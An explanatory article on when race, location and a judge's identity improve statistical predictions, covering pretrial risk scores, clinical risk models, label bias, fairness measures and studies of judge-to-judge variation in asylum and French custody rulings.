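# Race, Location and Judge Identity as Predictors: Proxy Variables, Fairness Measures and When Their Use Is Acceptable

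## What does it mean to predict with race, location or the judge?

Statistical prediction estimates an unknown outcome from records of similar people or cases. Courts, hospitals, lenders, insurers and schools use it, and some facts that make their estimates more accurate are ones whose use the law restricts or to which it gives no weight. A *protected characteristic* is a trait, such as race, sex or religion, whose use as a basis for decisions is restricted by law. A *legally irrelevant factor* is a fact that the governing rules give no weight in the decision, such as the judge's background. Legal scholars call this an "extra-legal factor", as Chen (2018) does in *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American law*. Statisticians, lawyers and philosophers disagree about when a model should use such facts, and the answer depends largely on what the prediction is for.

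Pre/Dicta sells lawyers forecasts of how a particular judge will rule on a motion, which is a request that a party makes to the court during a lawsuit, such as a request to dismiss the case. According to LawSites' *Legal Analytics Platform Pre/Dicta Expands Its Judicial Modeling* (2025), the company trains its models on 15 million past federal cases and includes each judge's education, political affiliation, net worth and geographic location. Users can also look up how Republican or female judges tend to rule on a given kind of motion.

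Doctors can estimate a patient's risk of breast cancer with the National Cancer Institute's online *Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tool*. It uses a woman's medical and reproductive history, and the history of breast cancer among her mother, sisters and daughters, to estimate the probability that she will develop invasive breast cancer in the next five years and up to age 90. The form also includes a question about race or ethnicity with six options, Fortune reported. Two women with identical histories can get different estimates because they chose different options.

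The New York City Criminal Justice Agency, a not-for-profit, interviews nearly everyone whom the police hold for arraignment, the first appearance before a judge. It then gives the judge a score for how likely the person is to return to court after release. The agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026) lists the eight factors in the score, which include how long the person has lived at their last two addresses but do not include race.

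### How a risk score works

The New York score is a good example because it is simple enough to work out by hand. Two research teams rebuilt it from *training data*, records of past cases whose outcomes are already known. *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York, 2020) describes their method. The teams collected records of about a million arrests from 2009 to 2015. They built candidate models on part of the data from 2009 to 2013 and tested them on arrests from 2014, because a model can fit old cases closely and still do badly on new ones. People who stayed in jail had no chance to miss a court date, so the teams had to estimate what those people would have done if released.

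A *predictor* is a variable that a model uses to estimate an outcome. Peterson (2020), in *CJA's Updated Release Assessment*, reports that the teams tested about 2,000 candidate predictors, all measuring past convictions, pending cases, community ties or past bench warrants (orders that a judge issues when someone fails to appear). The final model included eight, each assigned points according to its predictive strength in that model.

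Everyone starts with 25 points and loses some for each factor that applies. Suppose a man had one bench warrant eighteen months ago (minus 4) and one misdemeanour conviction two years ago (minus 1). He has no pending case, a settled address and a phone, so he keeps 20 points. In the agency's table, 83 of every 100 people with 19 or 20 points came back for all their court dates. If his last two addresses together covered less than three years, he would lose 2 more points, and at 18 the estimate would fall to 72 in 100.

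This is a *personal risk score*, an estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend, fall ill, default, drop out or, in this case, miss court. Someone then uses the estimate to decide how to treat that person. The estimate is based on a group of similar people and doesn't determine what will happen to the individual. The National Cancer Institute tells users of its breast cancer risk calculator that some women who never develop the disease have higher estimates than some women who do.

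To act on a score, a decision-maker needs a *threshold*, the risk level above which they act, for example by screening or detaining someone. New York's points run the other way, so a high score means low risk. At 19 points or more, the agency recommends release without bail, on the person's promise to return, whatever the charge. At 11 or fewer, it recommends against this. In between, the charge matters. At 18 points, the agency still recommends release for a person charged with a misdemeanour or non-violent felony, but for a violent felony its advice to the judge is "consider all options". So if the man in the example faces a violent felony charge, his short stay at two addresses has changed the advice.

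The teams had to choose where to draw these lines, because data alone could not determine it. Peterson explains that they chose to recommend release for as many people as possible without raising the projected number of missed appearances for any class of charge. A city more concerned about missed court dates, or about jailing people, could have used the same scores and drawn the lines elsewhere. The judge still makes the decision and is free to ignore the recommendation.

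A *race-aware* model takes race as an input when scoring a person, and a *race-blind* model does not. The breast cancer calculator is race-aware. The New York score is race-blind, but the agency's interviewers ask people their race, and the researchers used the answers to check how the score performs for different groups. Race in a dataset always depends on how someone chose to measure it. Here, the researchers followed their advisers' recommendation and sorted the answers into the categories that a judge or lawyer in the courtroom would be likely to perceive.

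A formula that leaves out race can still use information about race through proxies. A *proxy* is a variable, or a combination of variables, that predicts partly or wholly because it carries information about a protected characteristic. Housing is often suspected of being a proxy for race. Mapping Pretrial Injustice, a campaign site critical of pretrial tools, argues that questions about residence are linked to race because discriminatory lending kept many Black families from owning homes, and because tenants in communities of colour face more evictions. Some tools give housing much more weight than New York's does. The CPAT, for example, has 13 points for questions about owning or renting and 10 for a past prison sentence. *Beyond The Algorithm* (Center for Court Innovation, 2019) calls a tool unbiased only if its formula leaves out race, it predicts about equally well across racial groups,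 and its factors do not track race so closely that they stand in for it.

Three terms help in checking whether a score works equally well for different groups. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members for whom the outcome occurs. In the 2014 New York data, 13.0% of people released before their cases ended missed court; the rate was 14.5% for Black people, 12.6% for Hispanic people and 9.9% for White people. (Judges chose whom to release, so these figures do not show how each group as a whole would have behaved.) A score has *calibration* if, among people with the same score, the outcome occurs as often as predicted. If the table gives 93 in 100 for people with 23 or 24 points, about 93 in 100 of them should return to court. *Within-group calibration* requires this for each group separately, so about 93 in 100 Black people and about 93 in 100 White people with those points should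 return.

Calibration does not determine how a tool's errors are distributed. In an invented example, 130 of 1,000 released people will miss court and 870 will not. A tool flags 65 of the 130 and 87 of the 870.

- The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags: 87 out of 870, or 10%.
- The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool misses: 65 out of 130, or 50%.

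More than half of the people flagged (87 of 152) would have come to court. This figure is easily mistaken for the false positive rate, which divides the same 87 by everyone who would have come to court, flagged or not. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect score generally cannot equalise all of these measures at once.

All of these quantities depend on the recorded outcome. *Label bias* means that the recorded outcome differs systematically from the outcome of interest, as when arrests are used to measure crime, or treatment costs to measure illness. The New York data use bench warrants to measure failure to appear, and the researchers could not distinguish people who fled from people who overslept and came in the next morning. If judges tended to forgive people in one group who overslept but issue warrants for those in another, the records would exaggerate the difference between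 the groups, and so would any score built on them. The score could still pass a calibration test, because the test would use the same warrants.

### Irrelevant in law, useful in prediction

A fact that the law treats as irrelevant can still correlate with court decisions and so help to predict them, because rules about relevance only settle which considerations may justify a ruling. A judge who rules on a motion to dismiss, for example, must decide whether the complaint states a valid claim, and the judge's own wealth should not affect the answer. If wealthier judges nonetheless dismiss more cases, net worth will help to predict dismissals. Wealth may shape a judge's outlook, or wealthier judges may happen to sit in districts where plaintiffs bring weaker cases. Net worth would improve the forecast under either explanation, so the improvement alone doesn't show which one is right.

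A factor can also matter a great deal in law without helping to predict outcomes. For example, the burden of proof cannot help distinguish likely winners from likely losers where it is the same in every case.

Practising lawyers have long accepted this. In 1897 Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, defined the law as a prediction of what courts will do. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) cites his definition and lists people who act on such predictions: a plaintiff deciding whether to sue, a defendant weighing a settlement offer, an insurer setting money aside for a claim and an investor deciding what a lawsuit is worth. The paper's forecasting model uses the judge's track record, measured by experience and plaintiffs' success in similar earlier cases, and does not need the judge's politics or schooling.

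### Forecasting a court and scoring a person

A *court-outcome forecast* is a prediction of how a court or judge will rule, so it describes an institution, including its flaws. If a judge is biased against tenants, an accurate forecast will give tenants lower odds in that courtroom, which is useful for a tenant's lawyer to know. Removing the judge from the model would hide this from the lawyer without reducing the bias. A personal risk score is also a description, but someone with power over the person acts on it, so any unfairness in the score affects what happens to that person.

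Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, also discuss the two separately. They are sceptical of both because they think much of what determines a ruling or a life is missing from the data. They accept that a well-tested predictor of rulings could usefully give suggestions to a lawyer, who can disregard them, but they reject using it to make decisions or to give final recommendations to a decision-maker.

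The distinction depends on how a forecast is used, and it isn't sharp, because a forecast can harm someone even when no official relies on it. Axios' *AI tells lawyers how judges are likely to rule* (2023) raised the possibility that widespread forecasting would reduce the number of cases that reach court, especially where the plaintiff's lawyer earns a share of the winnings. A client is harmed if no lawyer will take the case because the judge seems unsympathetic. But the underlying problem is how the judge is expected to rule, and making the forecast less accurate would be a strange way to fix that.

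Courts in Malaysia have used predicted sentences as recommendations to judges. In February 2020 a magistrates' court in the state of Sabah began using a sentencing system that the judiciary had developed with a company, Sarawak Information Systems. From 2021 the courts introduced a version in Peninsular Malaysia. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026) describes that version. The judge enters the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record and, in drug cases, the quantity of drugs. The system returns a sentence range based on past sentences in comparable cases in Sabah and neighbouring Sarawak.

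A defence lawyer could use that range as a forecast, to tell the client roughly what sentence to expect. When a judge sees the same range, it serves as a recommendation for what sentence to give. Suppose that judges in the past gave foreign labourers longer sentences than citizens for the same offence. A forecast would have to include that difference to be accurate, but a recommendation that included it would pass the disparity on to the next foreign labourer. If the developers later updated the system with his sentence, the old pattern would look better supported than before.

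Malaysian officials call the system a non-binding guideline, and judges sometimes depart from it. In one reported case, the trial court went above the recommended sentence, and an appeal court then reduced the punishment without explaining why. The developer said it had removed the "race" variable, according to BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia* (2022). Removing it makes sense as a safeguard in a tool that influences new sentences, but would be an odd choice for a pure forecast, because if race had affected past sentences, leaving it out could only make the forecast worse. Nationality and occupation are still inputs, and either might carry some of the same information.

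### Three questions that people confuse

Disputes about these variables often conflate three questions: whether the variable predicts the outcome, whether using it helps or harms the people scored, and whether its use is permitted. Data can answer the first. The second depends on what a high score leads to, because a more accurate estimate may bring one person an earlier cancer screening and another a longer stay in jail. The third depends on law and institutional rules. US law separates *disparate treatment*, treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from *disparate impact*, where a neutral rule burdens one group more without adequate justification. In *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, Xiang and Raji (2019) criticize computer scientists for using both terms too loosely, treating any model with race as an input as disparate treatment and any gap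 in outcomes as disparate impact, when courts also consider intent and justification. Answering one of the three questions does not settle the others. New York's bail law, for instance, has required since January 2020 that the results of pretrial tools be free from discrimination by race, sex or national origin, and it separately requires that the tools be empirically validated.

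## Why can adding race make a prediction more accurate?

Race improves a prediction when people who match on every other input still differ in risk, on average, by race, whatever the cause of the difference. The economist Manski (2022) illustrates this in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* with the breast cancer calculator's questions about family history. A relative's cancer may help predict a patient's because families share genes or live in similar surroundings, and doctors use it without knowing how much each contributes. Race can likewise help predict an illness without being a biological cause of it.

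### Where the extra information comes from

Adding race makes a prediction more accurate when racial groups differ in risk even among people with the same blood pressure, age and other inputs to the model. A difference in base rates between whole groups isn't enough. If one group has more heart disease only because more of its members have high blood pressure, a model that includes blood pressure already accounts for the gap. When a gap remains, a race-blind model gives people with the same inputs one average estimate, which is too low for one group and too high for another. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, found this pattern when they averaged race out of three standard American risk models. If the original models are accurate, the averaged versions underestimated Black people's risk of cardiovascular disease and lung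 cancer, and overestimated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer.

A gap of this kind often means that the model lacks some factor that differs between the groups, such as pollution, poverty or the quality of medical care. The missing factor can also be as simple as body shape. Doctors assess a patient's lungs by comparing the volume of a full breath with the volume that a formula predicts for a healthy person, and many formulas have used race. Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, fitted such formulas to healthy adults in UK Biobank, a large British research database, and also tested them on an American health survey. For Black Americans, adding race to a formula with age, sex and height cut the average error by 29.5%. When the formula already included sitting height, adding race cut the error by 20.5%, and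 when it also included waist circumference, by only 0.9%. In the American data, race had therefore mostly been a proxy for body shape. In the British data, the benefit of adding race fell only from 47.4% to 40.3%, so other factors also contributed there.

Household smoke and air pollution explained almost none of the racial gap in that study. They may still contribute to it, because the researchers had measures of current exposure, and lungs may depend more on what someone breathed as a child. According to The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine*, Manski and his co-author John Mullahy see race as a temporary stand-in that medicine could drop once it has better measures of factors such as pollution.

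Race can also affect how much another input reveals. A simple model adds or subtracts a fixed amount for race, which is no help if, say, the stage of a tumour predicts its return more strongly in one group than in another. Statisticians handle this with an *interaction term*, which lets the weight on stage differ by race. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, tried it on 4,230 patients in Southern California who had had surgery for colorectal cancer. Their race-blind model tended to give Black patients estimates that were too high when their risk was low and too low when their risk was high. Its calibration slope for them was 1.51, where 1 is ideal. Adding race and its interaction with stage brought the slope to 1.09. (There were only 554 Black patients, so both figures are uncertain.)

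### When one group's records are worse

Sometimes the relation between a predictor and the outcome differs by race because clinics have worse information about one group. A patient's file may list no family history of cancer because no relative had it, because the patient doesn't know, or because nobody asked. If the last two reasons are more common among Black patients, "no family history" is less reassuring for them, and a race-blind model will underestimate their risk.

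*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) tested this idea with data on 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in twelve southeastern states. None had had colorectal cancer before joining the study, and 69% were Black. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a parent or sibling with colorectal cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%). Yet a slightly higher share of Black participants developed the disease within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%).

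The researchers then built two models of ten-year risk from age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. One was race-blind. The other included race and let the weight on family history differ by race. In the race-blind model, a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.26 for everyone. In the race-aware model, it multiplied the odds by 1.80 for White participants and by 1.02, almost no change, for Black participants. Among people who reported no affected relative, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of White participants.

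On data held back for testing, the race-aware model was better calibrated than the race-blind one for both groups, but only slightly better at ranking people by risk. Ranking is usually measured by the *AUC*, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who develops the disease than to a random person who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Among Black participants, adding race raised the AUC from 0.608 to 0.611. It had a larger effect on who counted as high-risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk under the race-blind model and 74.4% under the race-aware one, so if doctors offered screening to that half, more Black patients would get it.

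It is less clear how much of this comes from poor records. The study relied on what participants said about their relatives, so the researchers inferred the errors from the pattern of answers. The pattern remained when they controlled for education, income and insurance, and when they treated "don't know" in other ways. But a failure to report affected relatives would not by itself produce so large a difference. Suppose that 12% of Black participants really had an affected relative, about twice the share who reported one, and that this multiplied their risk by about 1.74, the figure for White participants when adjusted only for age. About 6 in 100 of those who reported no affected relative would then actually have one, which would lower the measured factor only to about 1.66. The factor measured for Black participants was 0.98. Either many people also reported cancers that their relatives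 did not have, or family history predicts less well in this group for some further reason. Adding race improves the estimates in both cases.

Characteristics other than race could help in this way. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* points out that questions about family history can also put recent immigrants at a disadvantage, because they may lack documents about their relatives' health.

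### A screening example

Better estimates are useful only if they lead to better decisions. Suppose a clinic is deciding whom to screen for a disease. Groups A and B have 1,000 members each, and all 2,000 people have the same values on every input except race. The disease affects 5% of group A and 15% of group B. Screening someone who has the disease gives 9 units of benefit, and screening someone who doesn't does 1 unit of harm. The average net benefit of screening someone with risk p is 9p − (1 − p), or 10p − 1, which is positive when p is above the threshold of 10%.

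| Policy | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Screen everybody | (50 × 9) − 950 = −500 | (150 × 9) − 850 = +500 | 0 |
| Screen only group B | 0 | +500 | +500 |

A race-blind score gives everyone a risk of 10%, which is exactly the screening threshold. The clinic can screen everybody or nobody, and the net benefit is zero either way. With a race-aware score, it screens only group B and gains 500 units. The race-blind score is correct on average for the 2,000 people, 200 of whom have the disease, but it is wrong about each group.

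Using race brings a gain on average, but it leaves some individuals worse off. Of the 1,000 people in group A, 50 have the disease, and the race-aware clinic screens none of them. If the clinic would otherwise have screened everybody, those 50 miss out on screening because their group's average risk is low, while the other 950 avoid an unnecessary test.

The example also puts the two groups on opposite sides of the threshold, where knowing race matters most. If their risks were 12% and 18%, the clinic would screen everybody whether or not it knew their race, so the more accurate score would bring no benefit. Real cases are often closer to this. For cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, Coots and colleagues estimated that at least 95% of people would get the same recommendation with or without race in the model. Most of the others were close to the threshold, where treatment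 does about as much harm as good, so changing their recommendation made little difference. The gains were larger when the researchers assumed that care was scarce, because a clinic with too few places must turn away people who would clearly benefit, and ranking them in the wrong order then does more harm.

### The argument that more information never hurts

Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, turn this reasoning into a general proof. Let x stand for the inputs that a doctor already uses and z for one more, such as race. Write p(x) for the risk of illness given x alone, and p(x, z) for the risk given both. The doctor chooses the treatment with the highest expected benefit. In the screening example this means choosing the larger of 10p − 1 (screen) and 0 (don't screen), and the proof says that

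average over z of max[10p(x, z) − 1, 0] ≥ max[10p(x) − 1, 0].

The left side is the average result when the doctor makes the best choice for each group, and the right side is the result when the doctor makes one choice for everyone. With the numbers above, the left side is the average of 0 for group A and 0.5 for group B, which is 0.25 per person, or 500 units for 2,000 people. The right side is 0. A doctor who knows z can always ignore it and treat everyone as before, so knowing it can't make the best available choice worse. The general rule is called Jensen's inequality. The gain per person is the share of patients whose treatment changes, multiplied by the average benefit of the change.

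Nothing in the proof is specific to race. It applies equally to blood pressure or a postcode, and Manski argues that anyone who wants to leave out race alone should explain why the social benefit outweighs the loss to patients. But the proof depends on several assumptions, most of which the three economists state openly:

- The estimates are correct. The doctor knows what share of people with each combination of inputs will fall ill.
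- The outcome in the data is the one that matters to the patient. The paper explicitly sets aside cases where it is a substitute, such as the cost of care.
- Treatment has the same benefits and harms for people of different races who match on the other inputs, so that one threshold suits everyone.
- One patient's care doesn't affect other patients, and the use of race does no harm in itself.
- Doctors classify a patient's race in the same way as the people who collected the data.

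The proof can hold without a shared threshold. If the benefits of treatment differ by race, a doctor who knows how they differ can use a separate threshold for each group, which makes race even more useful. Applying one threshold to everyone is dangerous when the right thresholds differ.

The assumption that using race does no harm is more controversial. Two critics of race-based medicine told The EDU Ledger that the practice does harm by legitimizing the idea of race. This is one of several moral objections that greater accuracy alone cannot resolve. By contrast, if the assumptions about correct estimates and the right outcome are false, adding race can make the predictions themselves worse.

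### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Under label bias, an input that helps a model predict arrests can make the model worse at predicting crime, even with unlimited data. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows when this happens. Its main example is neighbourhood, but the same logic applies to race.

Imagine two men who were each arrested four times last year. One lives in a heavily policed area, where 40% of offences lead to an arrest, and the other in a lightly policed area, where 20% do. So the first man probably committed about 10 offences and the second about 20. Suppose that comparable people in both areas average 10 offences a year, and that people tend to move halfway back towards that average from one year to the next. The first man will then commit about 10 offences this year and the second about 15.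 But the police will arrest the first man about four times (40% of 10) and the second about three times (20% of 15).

A model that uses neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first man, but a judge who reads its score as a measure of danger will rank the two men in the wrong order. A model without neighbourhood will give both men the same score because their records are identical. Equal scores are also an inaccurate measure of danger, but less so than scores in the wrong order.

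The rule that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive covers cases like this one. Suppose that, among people who match on all the other inputs, the candidate input is associated with a higher recorded outcome but a lower true one, or the reverse. Leaving it out then lowers the average squared error in predicting the true outcome, provided that the input would enter the model as a single term with the same weight for everyone. Under the rule, the input should also be left out if it has no relation to the true outcome once the others are known.

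Their formula implies that an input can make predictions less accurate even when its relations to reoffending and to rearrest have the same direction. Suppose that, among otherwise similar people, reoffending is 2 percentage points higher in one area than in another, while rearrest is 5 points higher. A model that leaves out the area treats the gap as zero, which is 2 points too low, while a model that includes it treats the gap as 5 points, which is 3 too high. In general, including the input reduces accuracy when the recorded gap is more than twice the true one. If the errors in the records are purely random, meaning unrelated to any of the inputs, more information still helps.

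The rule is hard to use because it depends on how neighbourhood relates to actual offending, which nobody has recorded. The data show how neighbourhood relates to arrests, but its relation to offending requires an assumption. Using 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019, the researchers trained one model to predict rearrest from age and number of past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since they couldn't observe who really reoffended, they simulated it under a range of assumptions. The model without location predicted the simulated offending better when they assumed that, among people of the same age and record, those arrested in heavily policed districts offended less, and the model with location did better when they assumed that those people offended substantially more. Whether to include location therefore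 depends on a belief about policing and crime, and accuracy in predicting arrests cannot show which belief is right.

In medicine, researchers can sometimes check a model against a better measure than the one it predicts. Hospitals have used predicted costs to choose patients for extra care, although White patients tend to have higher costs than equally sick Black patients because they have better access to treatment. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, using an artificial dataset that mimics real patient records. One used 150 inputs, including past costs, race, sex and age, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients selected by each model had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients however many places the programme had, and it also selected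 more Black patients. Because it left out past costs and all the demographic inputs at once, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from leaving out race.

A better remedy is to predict the right outcome. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* found a significant difference between the Black and White patients a model flagged as high-risk when the model predicted costs, but not when it predicted active chronic conditions. Manski quotes similar advice from a guide by Ziad Obermeyer and others, which says developers should worry about what a model predicts, not about its inputs. That works when someone has recorded the right outcome, but when the police have only arrest data, the inputs matter too.

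Whether a recorded outcome is the right one to predict depends on what the prediction is for. A hospital manager who wants to know how many beds to prepare needs to predict the admissions doctors will order, including any that reflect bias. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know how ill that patient is. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* suggests that race in such models probably stands in for unmeasured social conditions that affect both how patients arrive and what doctors decide. Including race could therefore help the manager but mislead the doctor.

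### Small samples and broad categories

Even with the right outcome, a model has to estimate the effect of race from a limited number of people. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) shows that adding sex and age can make predictions worse for some groups. The researchers trained a model to detect sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep, in 1,152 people. Adding sex and age group lowered the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%. But the error rate rose from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30, of whom there were only 49, and from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60. The model made one adjustment for sex and another for age, so it could not represent anything particular to older women. As a check, the researchers recommend training a second model without the characteristic and comparing the errors for every group.

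Giving each group its own weights solves that problem but needs more data. Khor and colleagues also tried a model in which the weight on every input could differ by race. Its AUC was lower than the race-blind model's, at 0.75 instead of 0.76 for White patients and 0.68 instead of 0.72 for both Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander patients. HealthITAnalytics reported that the researchers thought small subgroups might be the reason. Their simpler race-aware model, which improved calibration for Black patients, had a slightly lower overall net benefit than the race-blind model at the threshold they chose (64.6% of the maximum against 65.4%). Manski's proof rules out such a loss for a doctor who knows the true risks, but these models only had estimates.

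Racial categories can be too broad. American health records often put Indian and Chinese patients together as "Asian". In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) divided patients in 418,000 emergency department visits into 26 narrower groups and tested five risk scores on them. The scores' performance often varied more between the narrower groups within one category than between the broad categories, according to Medical Xpress (2023). An adjustment for "Asian" patients may therefore bring their average estimate closer to the truth while making the estimates for some of them less accurate.

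Racial categories also differ between places. When Shah and colleagues applied their British lung formulas to the American survey, the formulas had no category for Hispanic people, who had to be counted as "Other". Adding race to the formula with age, sex and height then increased the average error for Hispanic Americans by 22.1%. For Asian people, adding race to the same formula nearly halved the error in Britain but slightly increased it in the United States.

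## Why do the judge and the court predict how a case ends?

Legal formalism is the view that judges decide by applying rules to facts, so any competent judge would decide a given case in the same way. Legal realists think that rules leave room for choice and that the result depends partly on who is choosing. If the realists are right, a forecaster who already knows the facts and the law can predict the result better by also learning the judge's name, which would not help if the formalists are right.

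This test can mislead in both directions. As with a judge's wealth, the judge's name may improve a forecast only because of the cases that the judge hears. The name may also add nothing in a court where something other than law decides the cases, for example if all the judges equally distrust the same kind of witness without any legal basis.

### Refugee roulette

US immigration courts are a good place to test this because clerks assign cases within a court largely at random, so over many cases the judges should see a similar mix. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, used this to compare how often judges granted asylum, which protects people who fear persecution at home, and it led to much of the later research. It covered almost 80,000 cases from 2000 to 2004. Among the 23 Los Angeles judges who had each heard at least 50 Chinese applicants,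 grant rates for those applicants ranged from 9% to 81%, and for Colombian applicants in Miami they ranged from 5% to 88%. Courts also differed, with Orlando granting 76% of Chinese claims and Atlanta 7%. Female judges granted asylum more often than male judges, and a judge's previous work experience also helped to predict the result.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found something similar in 2016. It estimated how much a typical applicant's chances would vary between judges with the same recorded characteristics. For people who had applied before the government tried to remove them, the likely chances spanned a range of 47 percentage points.

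Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, dispute what these comparisons prove. They mainly argue that a grant rate doesn't show which cases a judge granted. If two judges each grant 50 of the same 100 claims, they may have granted the same 50 or disagreed on every claim. A large gap in rates does prove disagreement if the cases are the same, since judges who grant 9 and 81 claims out of 100 must differ on at least 72. But those rates come from the two most extreme of 23 judges in Los Angeles, and without them the gap there falls from 72 points to 50.

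The two statisticians also question whether the judges saw comparable cases. Some judges hear more cases involving children, and two judges who served in different years could never have received the same case. So the statisticians reanalysed about 92,000 applications filed in the 16 busiest courts between May 2007 and September 2014. For each application, they picked a second judge who was holding first hearings on the same day, then modelled how likely each of the two judges was to grant asylum, using facts such as the applicant's nationality, language and filing date.

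The records don't include the evidence for each claim, so any estimate of how often judges would agree depends on an assumption about how they respond to that evidence. If the missing evidence matters as much as the recorded facts, and judges interpret it in similar ways, two eligible judges would agree in 78% of cases. The estimated grant rates are compatible with agreement rates from 63% to 88%. Auerbach and Sobel conclude that the condemnation of immigration judges as partial is "largely unsubstantiated".

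That conclusion is stronger than the figures support, because judges who rarely grant asylum will often agree by chance. In the West Los Angeles data, only 8.8% of applications succeeded. Two judges who granted asylum at random at that rate would agree 84% of the time (0.912² + 0.088²), mostly by both refusing. In New York, where 55.8% succeeded, random decisions would produce 51% agreement. The researchers' estimate there is about 60% if the missing evidence adds nothing, and higher if it matters. About 60% of all the applications ended in neither a grant nor a denial, for example because the applicant withdrew. The study counts these as "not granted", which is sensible because a judge's reputation may prompt a withdrawal. But it means two judges can count as agreeing about a claim that neither would have decided.

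Even with 78% agreement, 22 cases in 100 would have ended differently before another available judge. A forecaster can use these differences, especially where a few judges account for much of them. Among the 20 New York judges with the most cases, six differed from their colleagues by more than 30 percentage points on average. Learning that one of those six has the case should change a forecast a great deal, and usually more than learning that one of the other fourteen has it.

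### How much a judge's name adds in French custody cases

*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) tests the realist prediction directly, using 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where a child should live after the parents separate. French law lists considerations, such as the child's wishes and each parent's abilities, but has no rule for weighing them. Zambrano chose the subject for that reason, so the results may not apply to areas of law with stricter rules.

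A language model extracted the facts from each judgment, including what each parent had asked for, any abuse, and the parents' jobs and housing. Zambrano then trained a separate model for each of the 13 judges with more than 300 rulings, and one pooled model on the rulings of all the other judges. According to the paper's abstract, the single-judge models scored as high as 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the pooled model.

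Both figures are *F1* scores, which combine two rates. *Precision* is the share of a model's predictions of an outcome that are correct. *Recall* is the share of cases with that outcome that the model correctly predicts. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either rate is low. Zambrano calculated F1 for each outcome (the child lives with the mother, with the father, or with each in turn) and averaged the three scores.

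The averaging matters because the outcomes are unbalanced. Children went to the mother in 67% of rulings, to the father in 22% and to both in 10%. A model that always predicted the mother would be right in 67% of cases, but its average F1 would be 27% because it would score zero on the other two outcomes. The drawback is that shared custody, the rarest outcome, counts for a third of the score even when the test includes very few examples of it.

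The 92.85% comes from one judge's model, which misclassified three of 63 test rulings. Only seven of those rulings ordered shared custody. If the model had also misclassified one of the seven as a ruling in the mother's favour, its score would have dropped to 90%. When Zambrano retrained it with a different balance of outcomes, it scored 86.54%. The 92.85% is also the highest of 78 scores (13 judges, three algorithms and two training runs), and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. The pooled model's 82.63% comes from different cases, a test set of 2,376 rulings by other judges.

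Zambrano also reports a fairer comparison, in which both kinds of model predict the same judge's rulings. These are the averages over the 13 judges in the second training run:

| Algorithm | Judge's own model (F1) | Pooled model (F1) | Judges whose own model did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.6% | 79.2% | 13 of 13 |
| Gradient boosting | 81.7% | 78.8% | 9 of 13 |
| Support vector classifier | 83.3% | 77.5% | 9 of 13 |

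The advantage is about three to six points instead of ten. It still supports the realists, and it is notable because the pooled model learned from far more rulings. But some of it may have other causes. Most of these judges sat in a single court, so their models could also have learned the habits of local colleagues and lawyers. The facts come from judgments that the judges wrote after deciding, and a judge may describe a parent in a way that supports the result. Each ruling covers one child, so if siblings were split between the training and test data, the scores would be too high.

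Zambrano argues that the patterns in one judge's rulings don't transfer to other judges. Models trained on one judge's rulings were less accurate on average for other judges' cases, but there were many exceptions. With the random forest method, for example, four other judges' models predicted the rulings of one judge at Caen better than that judge's own model did.

The family's wishes predicted the outcome much better than the judge's identity did. French judges may rule only on what the parties request. When Zambrano removed the parents' requests and the child's wishes from the pooled random forest model, its F1 fell from 79% to 61%. Removing evidence of abuse, neglect and addiction made almost no difference, perhaps because such evidence is absent from most files. The facts of the case therefore account for most of these models' predictive power, while the judge's identity adds a smaller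 but useful amount.

A judge's name can also give information about the case. Zambrano describes a 2020 experiment in which Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights from the judges' surnames alone and were right 65% of the time. Under that court's rules, the judge elected for the accused country sits on the case. A surname can therefore reveal which country is accused, and some countries lose more often than others for reasons that have nothing to do with the judge.

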